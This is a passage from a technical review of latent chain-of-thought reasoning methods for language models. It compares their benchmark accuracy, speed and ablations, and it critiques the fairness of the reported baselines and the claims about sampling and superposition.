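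The experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Yerram and colleagues come closest to this standard, although neither table includes a model trained on answers alone. On GSM8K, fine-tuned CoT beats the best latent method by 9.3 points in Tan and colleagues' experiments and by 8.0 points in Yerram and colleagues'. The experiment missing for ReGuLaR and LTF is modest. It would involve training a CoT model and an answer-only model with the same data and decoding as the latent model, and tuning each as carefully.

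## Accuracy on harder mathematics, code and molecules, and the time saved

The equations for a school arithmetic problem take about 25 tokens, so replacing them with latent states can't save much time. Competition mathematics, chemistry and programming need longer written reasoning, so replacing it could save more time but also lose more accuracy.

### One latent state for a whole solution

Wang and colleagues test the limit of compression by rendering an entire written solution as one image and training ReGuLaR to replace it with a single latent state. The model then has to do the reasoning in about two passes through the network, or while it writes the answer, instead of over dozens or hundreds of tokens.

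The training target also becomes coarser, because the whole solution has to fit into the same 512 by 512 pixels and single vector that previously held one equation. A solution that fills an A4 page shrinks by about 40% in height, which leaves letters of five or six pixels.

Zou and colleagues ran Latent Thought Flow (LTF) with one latent state on two of the same datasets. The Qwen model in both papers is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek trained on written reasoning from its much larger R1 model. Accuracy is in percent.

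| Dataset | Method | Latent states | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 1.5B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Aug-NL | CoLaR | 14.1 | 18.7 | 31.0 | 31.7 | 16.4 | 24.4 |
| GSM8K-Aug-NL | ReGuLaR | 1 | 20.2 | 32.6 | 38.6 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| AQUA-RAT | CoLaR | 23.8 | 24.2 | 31.7 | 35.8 | 33.2 | 31.2 |
| AQUA-RAT | ReGuLaR | 1 | 37.1 | 39.7 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 39.8 |
| AQUA-RAT | LTF | 1 | 39.4 | 43.2 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
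| MATH | CoLaR | 62.2 | 3.7 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 7.8 |
| MATH | ReGuLaR | 1 | 6.6 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 15.6 | 11.9 |
| MATH | LTF | 1 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 14.7 |

ReGuLaR beats CoLaR with every model on every dataset, but the margins vary widely. On GSM8K-Aug-NL, it leads by 1.5 points with the smallest Llama model and by 14.9 with the Qwen model, and the Qwen result accounts for more than half of the average lead. LTF's lead over ReGuLaR is steadier. On AQUA-RAT, it is 3 to 4 points whether ReGuLaR's score is taken as the original 39.8% or the 39.5% that Zou and colleagues measured.

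After reinforcement learning, CoLaR scores higher on MATH than it does in this table. It reaches 14.3% with a Qwen model and 7.1% with the smallest Llama model, close to ReGuLaR's 15.6% and 6.6%, but it still needs ten latent states with the Qwen model.

#### The missing written baseline

Neither comparison includes a model that writes out its reasoning. On GSM8K-Aug-NL, the nearest reference is Yerram and colleagues' fine-tuned chain-of-thought model, which reached 53.7% at the smallest size.

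Meta reports in its model cards that the three Llama models scored 30.6%, 48.0% and 51.9% on MATH when they wrote out their reasoning, without any fine-tuning on that dataset. The comparison with LTF is rough because Meta's prompts and scoring differ from those in the latent experiments. Still, the gap is large, growing from about 23 points with the smallest model to 35 with the largest.

AQUA-RAT's multiple-choice questions have five options each, so guessing scores about 20%. CoLaR scores 24.2% with the smallest model, barely better than guessing. ReGuLaR averages 39.8%, about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

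Both comparisons also lack a model trained on answers alone, which matters more here than on school arithmetic. On MATH, CoLaR uses 62 latent states and Coconut uses six, yet both are less accurate than ReGuLaR with one. Wang and colleagues blame errors that accumulate when latent states are computed from earlier ones without guidance. The single state may also contribute little, and ReGuLaR may do well mostly because it does not disturb the model's ability to answer directly. An answer-only model would help to separate these explanations.

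### Describing molecules

Wang and colleagues base their claim that ReGuLaR surpasses explicit chain-of-thought on molecule captioning. The model receives a molecule as a SELFIES string, a notation that writes atoms and bonds as text, and has to describe it in English. The benchmark comes from *MolReasoner* (2025), a system for written reasoning about molecules, and includes a written reasoning chain for each molecule.

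Wang and colleagues build ReGuLaR's training images by drawing each molecule in two dimensions with the chemistry program RDKit. They place the drawing above the written chain and print the molecule's SMILES string, another text notation, below the drawing. The whole image is the target for one latent state. The CoT and CoLaR models train on the written chains without drawings.

The scores measure how much the wording of a generated description overlaps with that of a reference description. BLEU-4 counts matching runs of up to four words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. A perfect match scores 1.

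| Model | BLEU-4, CoLaR | BLEU-4, ReGuLaR | ROUGE-L, CoLaR | ROUGE-L, ReGuLaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.040 | 0.269 | 0.190 | 0.464 |
| Llama 3B | 0.086 | 0.339 | 0.284 | 0.521 |
| Llama 8B | 0.139 | 0.369 | 0.345 | 0.544 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.052 | 0.255 | 0.180 | 0.451 |

Wang and colleagues report that ReGuLaR also beats explicit CoT on every measure and with every model, but without the drawings its performance is only comparable to CoT's. Matching CoT with one latent state would still save many steps, since the CoT and CoLaR models average between 164 and 581.

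#### Whether the comparison is fair

Wang and colleagues call the comparison "fair to some extent" because a drawing only changes the format of the data. RDKit computes the drawing from the molecule's structure, so the drawing adds no new facts, but it makes some facts much easier to find. For example, two atoms that close a ring can be far apart in a SMILES string but are side by side in a drawing. ReGuLaR's training targets have this advantage, and the CoT model's do not. A fairer comparison would give the CoT model the same help in text, such as the SMILES string and a list of the rings.

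The written chains also contain the correct description. In Wang and colleagues' examples, it appears at the bottom of the image, after the reasoning. ReGuLaR doesn't receive the image at inference, so the answer doesn't leak into the test. In training, however, the latent state's target encodes the description along with the reasoning, so the model could learn to predict the description without compressing any reasoning.

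A comparison with a model trained to write descriptions directly would show how much this matters, but Wang and colleagues don't report one. *MolReasoner* includes models fine-tuned without explicit reasoning and finds that its reasoning model outperforms them.

CoLaR is a weak baseline on this task. With the smallest Llama model, its BLEU-4 score is close to the 0.031 of GPT-4o, which Wang and colleagues didn't train on these descriptions. CoLaR's default setting should compress five tokens into one latent state, but with every model it uses more than half as many states as the CoT model uses tokens, probably because it didn't learn when to stop.

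Word overlap is a poor test of whether a molecule's description is correct. *MolSight* (2026), a system that describes molecules from pictures, warns that the overlap measures BLEU and ROUGE aren't sensitive to key information such as a molecule's identity. Reference descriptions use many stock phrases, such as "It is a conjugate acid of a", so a model can name the wrong compound and still match much of the wording. *MolSight* therefore relies mainly on MoleculeQA, which tests structure, source, properties and applications separately. Overlap measures remain common, and *LatentChem* (2026), another latent-reasoning system, uses them on ChEBI-20, a collection of 33,010 molecules with descriptions.

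### Writing programs

Tu and colleagues tested NF-CoT on Python programming, where a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on Ling-Coder, a dataset with 1.4 million Python examples. For each test problem, the model wrote 16 programs, and the score was the average percentage that passed.

| Model | MBPP | MBPP+ | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Average of four | LiveCodeBench |
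|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.5 | 53.8 | 78.2 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 17.7 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 63.3 | 52.7 | 84.6 | 69.5 | 67.5 | Not given |
| LaDiR | 66.8 | 59.5 | 87.4 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 21.3 |
| NF-CoT | 83.9 | 72.1 | 85.8 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 23.7 |
| NF-CoT after reinforcement learning | 85.4 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 80.2 | 81.4 | 25.1 |

On the four benchmarks used to test both, the latent method NF-CoT averages 80.0% and standard fine-tuning averages 67.5%. Tu and colleagues used the same base model and training data for both, so this comparison is better matched than any in the ReGuLaR and LTF papers. They conclude that the gain comes from modelling a distribution over lines of reasoning.

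However, NF-CoT had a source of training signal that the standard model lacked, a text encoder that Tu and colleagues built on a separate four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Most of the gain comes from the MBPP problems. NF-CoT leads standard fine-tuning by about 20 points on MBPP and MBPP+, by 8.8 on HumanEval+ and by only 1.2 on HumanEval. The "plus" versions contain the same kinds of problems with more tests, so the four benchmarks amount to two sets of problems. Standard fine-tuning on 1.4 million coding examples raised the MBPP score by only 2.8 points and slightly lowered the MBPP+ score. Other coding models with seven or eight billion parameters score between 76% and 82% on MBPP. A better fine-tuning run might therefore have closed some of the gap.

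LiveCodeBench is the hardest of the five benchmarks for these models. Across all five, NF-CoT averages 68.8%, compared with 55.8% for the untrained base model and 61.6% for LaDiR. No five-benchmark average exists for standard fine-tuning. OlympicCoder, a model that reasons in writing, averages 68.5%, nearly the same as NF-CoT. However, it solves 37.3% of LiveCodeBench, compared with 23.7% for NF-CoT. OlympicCoder has a different base model and different training data, so its higher LiveCodeBench score can't be attributed to written reasoning alone.

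Reinforcement learning raises NF-CoT's five-benchmark average from 68.8% to 70.1%. The model was trained on 20,000 further problems for 150 steps, with rewards based on unit tests. All five scores improved, by between 0.9 and 1.9 points. The standard model in the table had no reinforcement learning, so the fair comparison is with NF-CoT's scores before this training.

### What one step costs

Wang and colleagues measure efficiency by reasoning length, as do Zou and colleagues. Length is a good guide to time only if every step takes the same amount of time and reasoning takes up most of the total running time.

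Generating a latent state in ReGuLaR, LTF or NF-CoT takes about as much compute as generating a written token, plus a small amount for the latent head. In both cases the model keeps earlier keys and values in memory, so each pass through the network processes only one new position.

A denoising step in LaDiR or FLaRe processes a whole block of vectors at once. For a single question, a step can take little longer than generating one token, because the processor spends most of its time loading the network's weights. The extra arithmetic starts to add noticeable time when many questions are processed together. Guidance doubles the number of predictions, so FLaRe's 20 steps require 40, each over eight slots.

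Tu and colleagues timed NF-CoT and LaDiR on HumanEval with the same eight-billion-parameter base model, 64 latent vectors and 16 programs per problem.

| | NF-CoT | LaDiR |
|---|---|---|
| Latent steps in sequence | 64 | 30 |
| Time for latent reasoning | 173.5 seconds | 468.2 seconds |
| Time for writing the programs | 152.1 seconds | 157.1 seconds |
| Total | 325.6 seconds | 625.3 seconds |
| Computation per program (trillion operations) | 19.9 | 49.3 |

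LaDiR takes fewer than half as many steps as NF-CoT but spends 2.7 times as long on them. For the whole batch of programs, the average is 2.7 seconds per latent step in NF-CoT and 15.6 seconds per denoising step in LaDiR. Because a denoising step takes almost six times as long, comparing step counts alone would wrongly rank LaDiR as faster.

The whole run is only 1.9 times as fast, because writing the programs takes about the same time in both systems. Even if latent reasoning took no time, NF-CoT would be at most 2.1 times as fast as it is now.

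#### Compared with written reasoning

Tu and colleagues didn't time a model that writes out its reasoning. They estimate that 64 latent vectors stand for an average of 385 tokens, a sixfold reduction. If a written token took as long as a latent step, the written version would take about 1,200 seconds in total, 3.7 times as long as NF-CoT.

The real advantage may be smaller. The sample programs that Tu and colleagues print are all longer than 64 tokens, yet writing the answers took less time than drawing 64 latent vectors, so a written token seems to have taken less time than a latent step in this set-up. They wrote the answers with vLLM, software designed to generate tokens quickly for many requests at once.

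Fixed costs matter even more on school arithmetic. Shen and colleagues measured 0.73 seconds for an answer with written equations. A direct answer accounts for 0.16 seconds of that, so the reasoning takes about 0.023 seconds per token. If ReGuLaR's latent states took as long per state, its average of 3.7 states would bring the total to about 0.25 seconds. The answer would arrive only about three times as fast, even though the reasoning would be one-seventh as long.

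Tu and colleagues estimate that LaDiR needs 6.7 times as much computation as NF-CoT for the main training stage, not counting the encoder that both systems depend on. The computation saved at inference can make up for training if the model answers many questions, but in a small project training may use more computation than is saved at inference.

### Reported speed-ups for FLaRe and MarCos

Ouali and colleagues report that FLaRe reaches 97% of explicit CoT's accuracy at 3.9 times the speed. In their main GSM8K results, however, it reaches only 95% of the CoT model's accuracy with one billion parameters and 90% with three billion. Averaged over the four arithmetic test sets, the smaller model again reaches 95%. The 97% must therefore refer to a different comparison.

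Step counts don't explain the speed-up either. FLaRe takes 20 denoising steps in its standard setting, while a fine-tuned CoT model writes about 27 tokens of equations. If each step took as long as a token, FLaRe's reasoning would be at most 1.4 times as fast. A 3.9-fold speed-up would require longer written solutions, fewer denoising steps or much faster steps. For these reasons, the headline pair of numbers isn't a reliable guide to how fast FLaRe runs when it achieves its main GSM8K score.

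Liu and colleagues report that MarCos is up to 15.7 times faster. Much of this speed-up comes from using only three thinking steps and not writing out the intermediate sentences. The speed-up is larger when the written solution is longer, so 15.7 is a best case. Harder problems get no extra computation because the number of steps is fixed.

The version with random control vectors solved only 18.0% of GSM8K problems, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly a variational model could reach the accuracy of a good CoT model.

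### Model size

The largest models that use latent reasoning in these experiments have eight billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B is the largest model tested by both Wang et al. and Zou et al., and Tu et al. use Qwen3-8B-Base. GPT-4o and the full DeepSeek-R1 appear only in the molecule experiment, for comparison, and don't use latent reasoning.

The distilled Qwen model is the closest of these to a modern reasoning model, since it learned from R1's long written chains. DeepSeek reports that the model solves 83.9% of a 500-problem subset of MATH when it writes out its reasoning. With one latent state, it solves 15.6% of MATH under ReGuLaR and 17.2% under LTF. The test sets and training differ, but the gap of more than 60 points suggests that a single latent state preserves little of the accuracy this model reaches with a long written chain.

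## Ablations: what the prior, the reconstruction loss and random sampling contribute

A benchmark score measures a whole system, so researchers use ablations to find out which parts produce the accuracy. They remove or replace one component, train the system again and measure the change. The size of the change depends on everything that stays in place. If two components do the same job, removing either one lowers accuracy only slightly, even if removing both lowers it much more. A large drop may come partly from the learning rate and other settings, which researchers choose with the component present and which may not suit training without it. A small drop may be due to chance, because two training runs with identical components can also differ.

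Wang and colleagues ran their ablations of ReGuLaR on the one-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy is in percent.

| Version of ReGuLaR | Average | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45.6 | 34.9 | 8.3 | 50.1 | 89.2 |
| Deterministic latent states | 44.2 | 32.6 | 7.2 | 48.9 | 88.1 |
| Targets from text instead of images | 42.3 | 28.3 | 6.5 | 47.5 | 86.9 |
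| No reconstruction loss | 41.9 | 27.3 | 6.0 | 47.7 | 86.4 |
| No KL term | 13.1 | 6.5 | 1.7 | 34.4 | 9.9 |
| Neither KL term nor reconstruction loss | 12.8 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 35.7 | 8.3 |

### The KL term

Removing the KL term lowers the score by 32.5 points, far more than any other change. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither the correct answers nor reconstructing the text guides the model enough without the text-conditioned distribution, which they call the prior.

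Without the KL term, ReGuLaR does worse than iCoT, which answers immediately, using no latent states at inference, and averages 24.6% in the same framework. The gap is only 2 points on SVAMP, where most problems need a single operation, but 28 points on MultiArith. Missing guidance alone doesn't explain such a low score, because the model could learn to ignore latent states that were merely uninformative. The states seem to make its answers worse, perhaps because nothing keeps them at a scale that the mostly frozen network can use.

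This ablation also removes three things at once, because the KL term gives each latent state a target computed from the written step, keeps the means at a certain scale, and pushes the spreads towards 1. One could separate these effects by keeping the KL term but pulling every latent state towards the same standard normal distribution, as ATP-Latent does. That would preserve the scale and the spread while removing the content of the written steps. The ablation alone shows that ReGuLaR's training fails without the KL term, but not how much of the failure comes from losing that content.

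### The reconstruction loss

The reconstruction loss adds 3.7 points with the KL term and 0.3 points without it, so its value depends on training having already made the latent states usable. Most of the benefit is on GSM8K, where the loss adds 7.6 points, compared with 2 to 3 on each of the other sets.

Wang and colleagues call the two terms "mutually indispensable", which is too strong for the reconstruction loss. Without it, ReGuLaR keeps 92% of its average accuracy and still matches CoLaR's 41.7%. The result also makes posterior collapse less of a worry. Only the answer loss works against collapse in this version, yet the model reaches 86.4% on MultiArith, where iCoT reaches 38.2%. It would be unlikely to do so if the targets had collapsed, because the latent states would then hold no information.

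Tan and colleagues tested the similar loss in CoLaR. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.6 points with five tokens per latent state and by 0.6 points with two. The smaller effect may be because CoLaR's targets are sums of token embeddings, so they already identify the tokens fairly directly.

### Images, text and the rendering settings

ReGuLaR scores 3.3 points lower when its targets come from pooled token embeddings instead of images. Wang and colleagues argue that pooling blurs the structure of a reasoning step, such as the spatial layout of an arithmetic operation, and that an image preserves that structure.

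But the two versions differ in more than layout. The images pass through a trained vision encoder with about 380 million parameters, which can relate each symbol to its neighbours before the averaging. The token embeddings are averaged without such processing, so their order is lost. A text encoder that reads the tokens in order would also preserve that order, and FLaRe's text encoder preserves enough for its decoder to reproduce nearly every chain exactly. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues would have needed to test the image encoder against a text encoder of similar size, which they didn't do.

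Average accuracy stayed between 44.5% and 45.6% when the font size in the images varied from 9 to 20 points, and between 44.2% and 45.6% when the resolution varied from 72 to 300 dots per inch. These changes may make little difference to the encoder because it resizes every cropped image, so a short equation looks much the same whatever its original size.

Changing the encoder's mode is a more serious test, since the default mode produces 64 visual tokens and the largest produces 400. The two largest modes also pad the image instead of stretching it, so a short equation fills only a small part of the canvas and most of the tokens cover blank space. Accuracy nevertheless stayed between 44.3% and 45.8%. Wang and colleagues infer that the averaged vector captures the general meaning of a step rather than its fine visual detail.

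That conclusion casts some doubt on the claim that spatial layout explains the advantage over text, but it doesn't refute it, because every version keeps the symbols in order, and order is most of the layout in a one-line equation. Shuffling the symbols within each image would test the claim directly. If accuracy stayed the same, layout wouldn't explain the gain.

#### A yardstick for chance

The rendering experiments also give a rough measure of how much ReGuLaR's accuracy varies between training runs. Their ten trained models, including the default, differ only in details that had no clear effect. The models' average accuracies range from 44.2% to 45.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

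Removing the reconstruction loss or using text-based targets probably does hurt performance, since each of those models scores about two points below the worst of the ten. The deterministic model scores 44.2%, the same as the model trained on images at 96 dots per inch, and the two also tie on GSM8K at 32.6%. The default model has the highest GSM8K score of the ten, so if the ten models are equivalent and differ only by luck, comparing an ablation with the default exaggerates the ablation's effect.

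The published confidence intervals don't resolve this question. On GSM8K, they separate the default model from the 96-dot model as clearly as from the deterministic one, so they are too narrow to account for differences between training runs.

### Sampled and deterministic latent states

Wang and colleagues attribute the 1.4-point gain from sampling to avoiding mean collapse, the tendency of a deterministic predictor to output an average of several valid next steps.

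Sampling from a single normal distribution doesn't remove the average. Since ReGuLaR's KL term favours a mean midway between the valid steps and a spread of 1, a sample is the blurred average plus noise. Whether the noise can turn it into one of the steps depends on how far apart the targets are:

- With targets 2 units apart, 32% of samples land at least as far from the midpoint as a target does, measured along the line between them. But the two steps are then hard to tell apart, since 16% of states drawn around one target are closer to the other.
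- With targets 6 units apart, only 0.1% of states are ambiguous in this way, but just 0.3% of samples get as far from the midpoint as a target.

The states can be distinct or within reach of the noise, but not both.

A sequence of normal distributions is more flexible, because $z_2$ could depend on the noise in $z_1$. ReGuLaR's KL term doesn't train the model to use this dependence. During training, the model samples $z_1$ given only the question, so the noise in $z_1$ is unrelated to which solution the dataset contains. The best mean for $z_2$ under the KL term is therefore again an average over solutions, whatever $z_1$ was. Only the answer loss can reward a $z_2$ that continues the solution $z_1$ began. In NF-CoT, by contrast, the earlier vectors come from the written solution during training, so the model can learn which second step belongs with which first step.

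GSM8K-Aug also gives the model little to average, since nearly every question has only one written solution. Any averaging must happen across similar questions. If mean collapse is the cause, sampling should help more when training includes several solutions per question, which would be simple to test.

In CoLaR the gain from sampling is even smaller. Tan and colleagues report average accuracies of 41.7% with sampling and 41.3% without it at five tokens per latent state, and 48.8% and 48.2% at two. On MATH, the Qwen model scored 8.9% with sampling and 9.0% without it, but it used 57 latent states with sampling and 99 without. Sampling raised the Llama model's accuracy from 3.1% to 5.3%. Tan and colleagues conclude that hard problems require exploration, but only one of their two models was more accurate with sampling.

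The best evidence that averaging can do harm comes from programming. Tu and colleagues replaced NF-CoT's flow with a squared-error loss, under which the best prediction is the average of the possible codes. The average score over five benchmarks fell from 68.8% to 32.7%. A programming problem usually has many valid solutions, so there is more to average than in school arithmetic. But 32.7% is 23 points below the score of the base model, which has no latent vectors. The vectors seem to have disrupted the model, as with ReGuLaR's missing KL term, so averaging may be only part of the reason for the drop.

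Noise can also help because a model trained on noisy latent states learns to tolerate the small errors it will make in them at inference. This benefit is unrelated to choosing between solutions. Training ReGuLaR with noise but using the means at inference would separate it from the benefit of sampling.

### Why a more faithful code can be harder to generate

ReGuLaR uses images to preserve as much of the written reasoning as possible. Ouali and colleagues tested whether preserving more of it helps in FLaRe, where preservation is easy to measure. They trained 66 autoencoders, each an encoder and decoder for written chains, and varied the code size, noise, loss, networks and data. For each autoencoder, they recorded how many unseen chains the decoder reproduced exactly, and how often a flow model trained on its codes produced a code that decoded to the correct answer.

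The correlation between the two was −0.12. With 66 cases this is indistinguishable from zero, so exact reconstruction was no guide to accuracy. That doesn't make reconstruction irrelevant, because opposite effects can cancel out when one pools experiments that vary different things. A larger decoder, for example, improved both measures, whereas a wider code improved one and damaged the other:

| Slots × numbers per slot | Exact reconstruction | Direct accuracy | Decoded accuracy |
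|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 256 | 93.7% | 42.7% | 48.1% |
| 8 × 512 | 96.8% | 47.1% | 53.2% |
| 8 × 768 | 96.4% | 44.4% | 49.7% |
| 16 × 512 | 98.6% | 39.7% | 45.3% |
| 32 × 512 | 99.4% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

Going from 8 to 32 slots raises reconstruction by 2.6 points and cuts direct accuracy by 21.7 points. The flow is conditioned only on the question, but it has to generate every detail that the encoder stores. For the spoons problem, exact reconstruction requires the code to record whether the second equation is 5\*3 = 15 or 3\*5 = 15. The question doesn't determine the order and the answer doesn't depend on it, but the flow's squared-error loss still penalises the wrong order.

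Errors also add up. If a flow got each independent detail right 98% of the time, it would get all 8 details right in 85% of cases and all 32 right in 52%. Real slots aren't independent details, but having more of them still makes an error more likely.

Part of the drop could come from the training schedule. When several entries of a code hold the same information, the network can average out the noise in them, so a wide code stays readable at noise levels that would make a narrow one unreadable. Training therefore has to concentrate on noisier codes. Ouali and colleagues found that the required shift towards noise grows with the size of the code. A schedule that suits 8 slots would then give 32 slots too little training at high noise.

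When FLaRe's autoencoder is trained without noise, neighbouring codes decode to different chains, so a generated code that is slightly off may keep the plan but change the numbers, for example to 21/7 = 4. Noise makes the decoder map a whole region of codes to the same chain. Training without any of the three kinds of corruption gave the best reconstruction, 99.8%, but direct accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 47.1% with all three. Removing only the noise on the codes lowered direct accuracy to 44.5%. The autoencoder does not choose between solutions, so the benefit of noise comes from tolerance to errors in the generated codes, which could also account for some of ReGuLaR's gain from sampling.

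The flow would also have to generate details of wording. When the encoder read English explanations instead of equations, eight slots reproduced fewer than half of the chains exactly, and direct accuracy was about 10 points lower than with FLaRe's final design.

#### Several solutions per question

Ouali and colleagues then kept the autoencoder fixed and changed the flow's training data. Adding the alternative solutions for existing questions raised direct accuracy by 2.1 points and decoded accuracy from 56.7% to 59.7%. Adding 166,000 solutions for new GSM8K-style questions left direct accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.7%, and raised decoded accuracy to 58.5%. Adding competition-style questions lowered direct accuracy to 46.3%.

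They suggest that a flow trained on one code per question tends to memorise that code, while training on several codes teaches it to map different noise to different solutions. The two-point gain in direct accuracy comes from single training runs, so it needs repeating. Still, a flow can represent several solutions, whereas ReGuLaR's single normal distribution would have to average more steps if the same data were added.

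#### Learning to read imperfect codes

Changing the codes that the model reads when it learns to answer produced a larger gain. Direct accuracy was 45.7% when the model learned from the encoder's exact codes and 53.3% when it learned from FLaRe's usual mix of noisy codes and the model's own rough predictions. Decoded accuracy hardly changed (57.2% and 57.3%), so the model became better at using its codes without producing better ones.

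The second training stage supports the same conclusion, because its 3.8-point gain in direct accuracy disappeared without the answer loss. Using the model's own correct solutions as flow targets added almost nothing. Accuracy was 59.1% with the full method and 59.0% without the loss on those solutions. But when Ouali and colleagues kept that loss and stopped checking whether the solutions were correct, accuracy fell to 57.1%, so checking helped mainly by keeping out wrong targets.

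### Does repeated sampling help?

If a model can sample different lines of reasoning, it should solve more problems with several samples than with one. Ouali and colleagues drew 16 latent samples per GSM8K question from FLaRe and three deterministic models: CODI, Coconut and PCCoT, which refines a block of latent states in parallel. They added noise to the deterministic models' states, using the largest amount that kept validation accuracy within two points of their noise-free accuracy.

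| Model | One answer | At least one of 16 correct | Majority vote | Distinct answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI with noise | 55.6% | 59.1% | 54.9% | 1.5 |
| PCCoT with noise | 54.1% | 54.9% | 52.2% | 1.3 |
| Coconut with noise | 36.0% | 40.6% | 34.5% | 1.9 |
| FLaRe stage 1, decoded | 61.2% | 77.8% | 64.4% | 3.4 |
| FLaRe stage 1, direct | 55.3% | 67.1% | 55.6% | 2.7 |
| FLaRe stage 2, decoded | 62.6% | 77.3% | 64.4% | 2.9 |
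| FLaRe stage 2, direct | 59.1% | 66.2% | 58.2% | 1.9 |

Pass@16, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, rises by 14.7 to 16.6 points for FLaRe's decoded answers and by less than 5 for the deterministic models. This comparison favours FLaRe because its decoder writes out equations while the other models answer directly. With direct answers, FLaRe gains 11.8 points after the first stage and 7.1 after the second, still more than the other models.

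A high pass@16 is useful only if something, such as a program's tests, can pick out the correct answer. Guessing can also raise it: a model with a 5% chance of hitting the right answer on each try would find it within 16 tries 56% of the time. FLaRe's decoded samples contain about three different answers per question, and at most one of them is correct, so much of the variety comes from different wrong answers.

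Sampling does produce some real variety in the solutions, though. At the start of the second stage, FLaRe drew eight codes for each new question and found a correct solution for about 65% of the questions. Those questions had an average of 2.5 to 2.7 distinct correct chains, although two chains count as distinct even if they differ only in the order of a multiplication.

Majority voting works without knowing the correct answer, so it is closer to practical use. It raises FLaRe's decoded accuracy by 3.3 points after the first stage and 1.8 after the second. With direct answers, as in normal use, it raises accuracy by 0.3 points after the first stage and lowers it by 0.9 after the second. FLaRe's latent samples differ enough to improve coverage, but so far a user who can't check the answers gains almost nothing from drawing more samples.

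#### Programs with and without latent sampling

In programming, unit tests can identify a correct solution among many samples. Tu and colleagues drew up to 128 programs per problem from NF-CoT, LaDiR and the base model. On HumanEval+, the share of problems with at least one passing program rose by 19.2 points for NF-CoT, from 78.3% with one sample to 97.5% with 128. It rose by 17.0 points for LaDiR and 16.5 for the base model. On MBPP+, the share rose from 72.1% to 87.5% for NF-CoT, while the base model reached only 72.0% with 128 samples.

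The base model has no latent vectors, so all its variety comes from sampling tokens, yet it gains almost as many points on HumanEval+. NF-CoT has fewer unsolved problems left to gain, but extra samples solve a larger share of them. They solve 88% of the HumanEval+ problems that NF-CoT misses on average with one sample, compared with 63% for LaDiR. But NF-CoT also samples its answer tokens at a temperature of 0.6, and the curves don't separate the effect of sampling tokens from that of sampling latent vectors. Comparing many answers drawn from one latent sequence with one answer drawn from each of many sequences would separate them.

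Tu and colleagues also compared the structure of passing programs on four HumanEval problems. On a scale where identical programs score 1, the average similarity was 0.47 for NF-CoT and 0.55 for the base model. Nearly all of the difference came from one date-validation problem, where the base model mostly repeated one approach, while NF-CoT also used regular expressions, exception handling and a date library. On the other three problems, similarity was less than 0.02 lower for NF-CoT than for the base model.

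Reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs more alike. When Tu and colleagues applied it to written tokens, accuracy improved for small numbers of samples, but with many samples the model did no better than before training. After reinforcement learning, NF-CoT did better than its earlier version at every number of samples. This training was short and changed single-sample accuracy by less than two points, so longer training might reduce the variety of its outputs.

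### Several paths in one vector

Sampling would matter less if a deterministic latent state could hold several lines of reasoning at once. Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut's states do this, which researchers call superposition. For the spoons problem, $z_1$ would represent both 21/7 and 5/7, and later states would continue both lines of reasoning before the model produces an answer.

A latent state midway between two valid steps can be described as superposition or as mean collapse. Such a state is harmful unless the network can use it as a compact record of both steps. Theoretical work has shown that a transformer can benefit from such states when it searches a graph, so the important question is whether trained language models learn to use them.

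Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for superposition in three kinds of model. They began with Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training and feeds an ordinary language model a weighted average of token embeddings in place of one token. In QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, replacing an average with its most likely token barely changed the internal activations (cosine similarity 0.996). But the averages were typically close to a single token already, with about the entropy of a mixture that has 95% of its weight on one token, so this test can't show how the model would treat two equally likely steps.

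Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut to fine-tune four pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that Hao and colleagues designed to reward exploring several paths. Each puzzle gives a network of statements such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories an individual belongs to. Removing the latent states lowered accuracy by at most one point. When the researchers decoded the states with the language head, the final answer already dominated at the first position. In contrast, a model that wrote out its reasoning favoured the correct next step first and the final answer only at the end. The Coconut models had apparently learned to find the answer in one pass and copy it to the later positions.

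Small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles behaved differently. A two-layer model solved 94.5% of them with latent states and 13.8% without, and its states gave weight to both the correct next step and other possible ones. Widening the embedding improved accuracy much more than adding layers did, as expected if a vector has to represent several candidate steps.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining causes the difference. A model that has learned to predict the next token narrows its choice to one token in its last layers, and Coconut takes its latent state after that narrowing. Their trained models worked on logic puzzles rather than arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to CODI or to a deterministic ReGuLaR. But the noise experiments on GSM8K are consistent with this explanation. In more than half of the cases where CODI or PCCoT gave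 a wrong answer, all 16 noisy samples repeated it. If the latent state had also held a correct alternative, noise of that size should have produced it more often.

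## Tests of whether the answer depends on the latent states

A latent-reasoning model can learn a shortcut from question to answer that makes little use of the latent states, and iCoT solves some arithmetic problems without latent states. Answering the spoons problem correctly with 15 therefore doesn't show that $z_1$ and $z_2$ contributed to the answer.

Researchers test whether the answer depends on the latent states by changing the states and checking whether the answer changes. They delete the states, replace them with zeros, noise or an average, swap them between questions, or edit them slightly. They also decode states into text, which can show what information a state contains but not whether the answer uses it.

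Deleting the latent states or setting them to zero is the simplest test, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Both changes give the model an input that never occurred in training, so accuracy can fall even if the states held nothing useful. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may have another way to reach the answer that it uses only when the states are missing. Replacing a state with its average over many questions is less disruptive. It removes the information about the particular question, but the average still resembles a normal input.

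Ouali and colleagues tried several replacements on FLaRe, which generates one code for the whole solution. The figures are accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Code that the model reads | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
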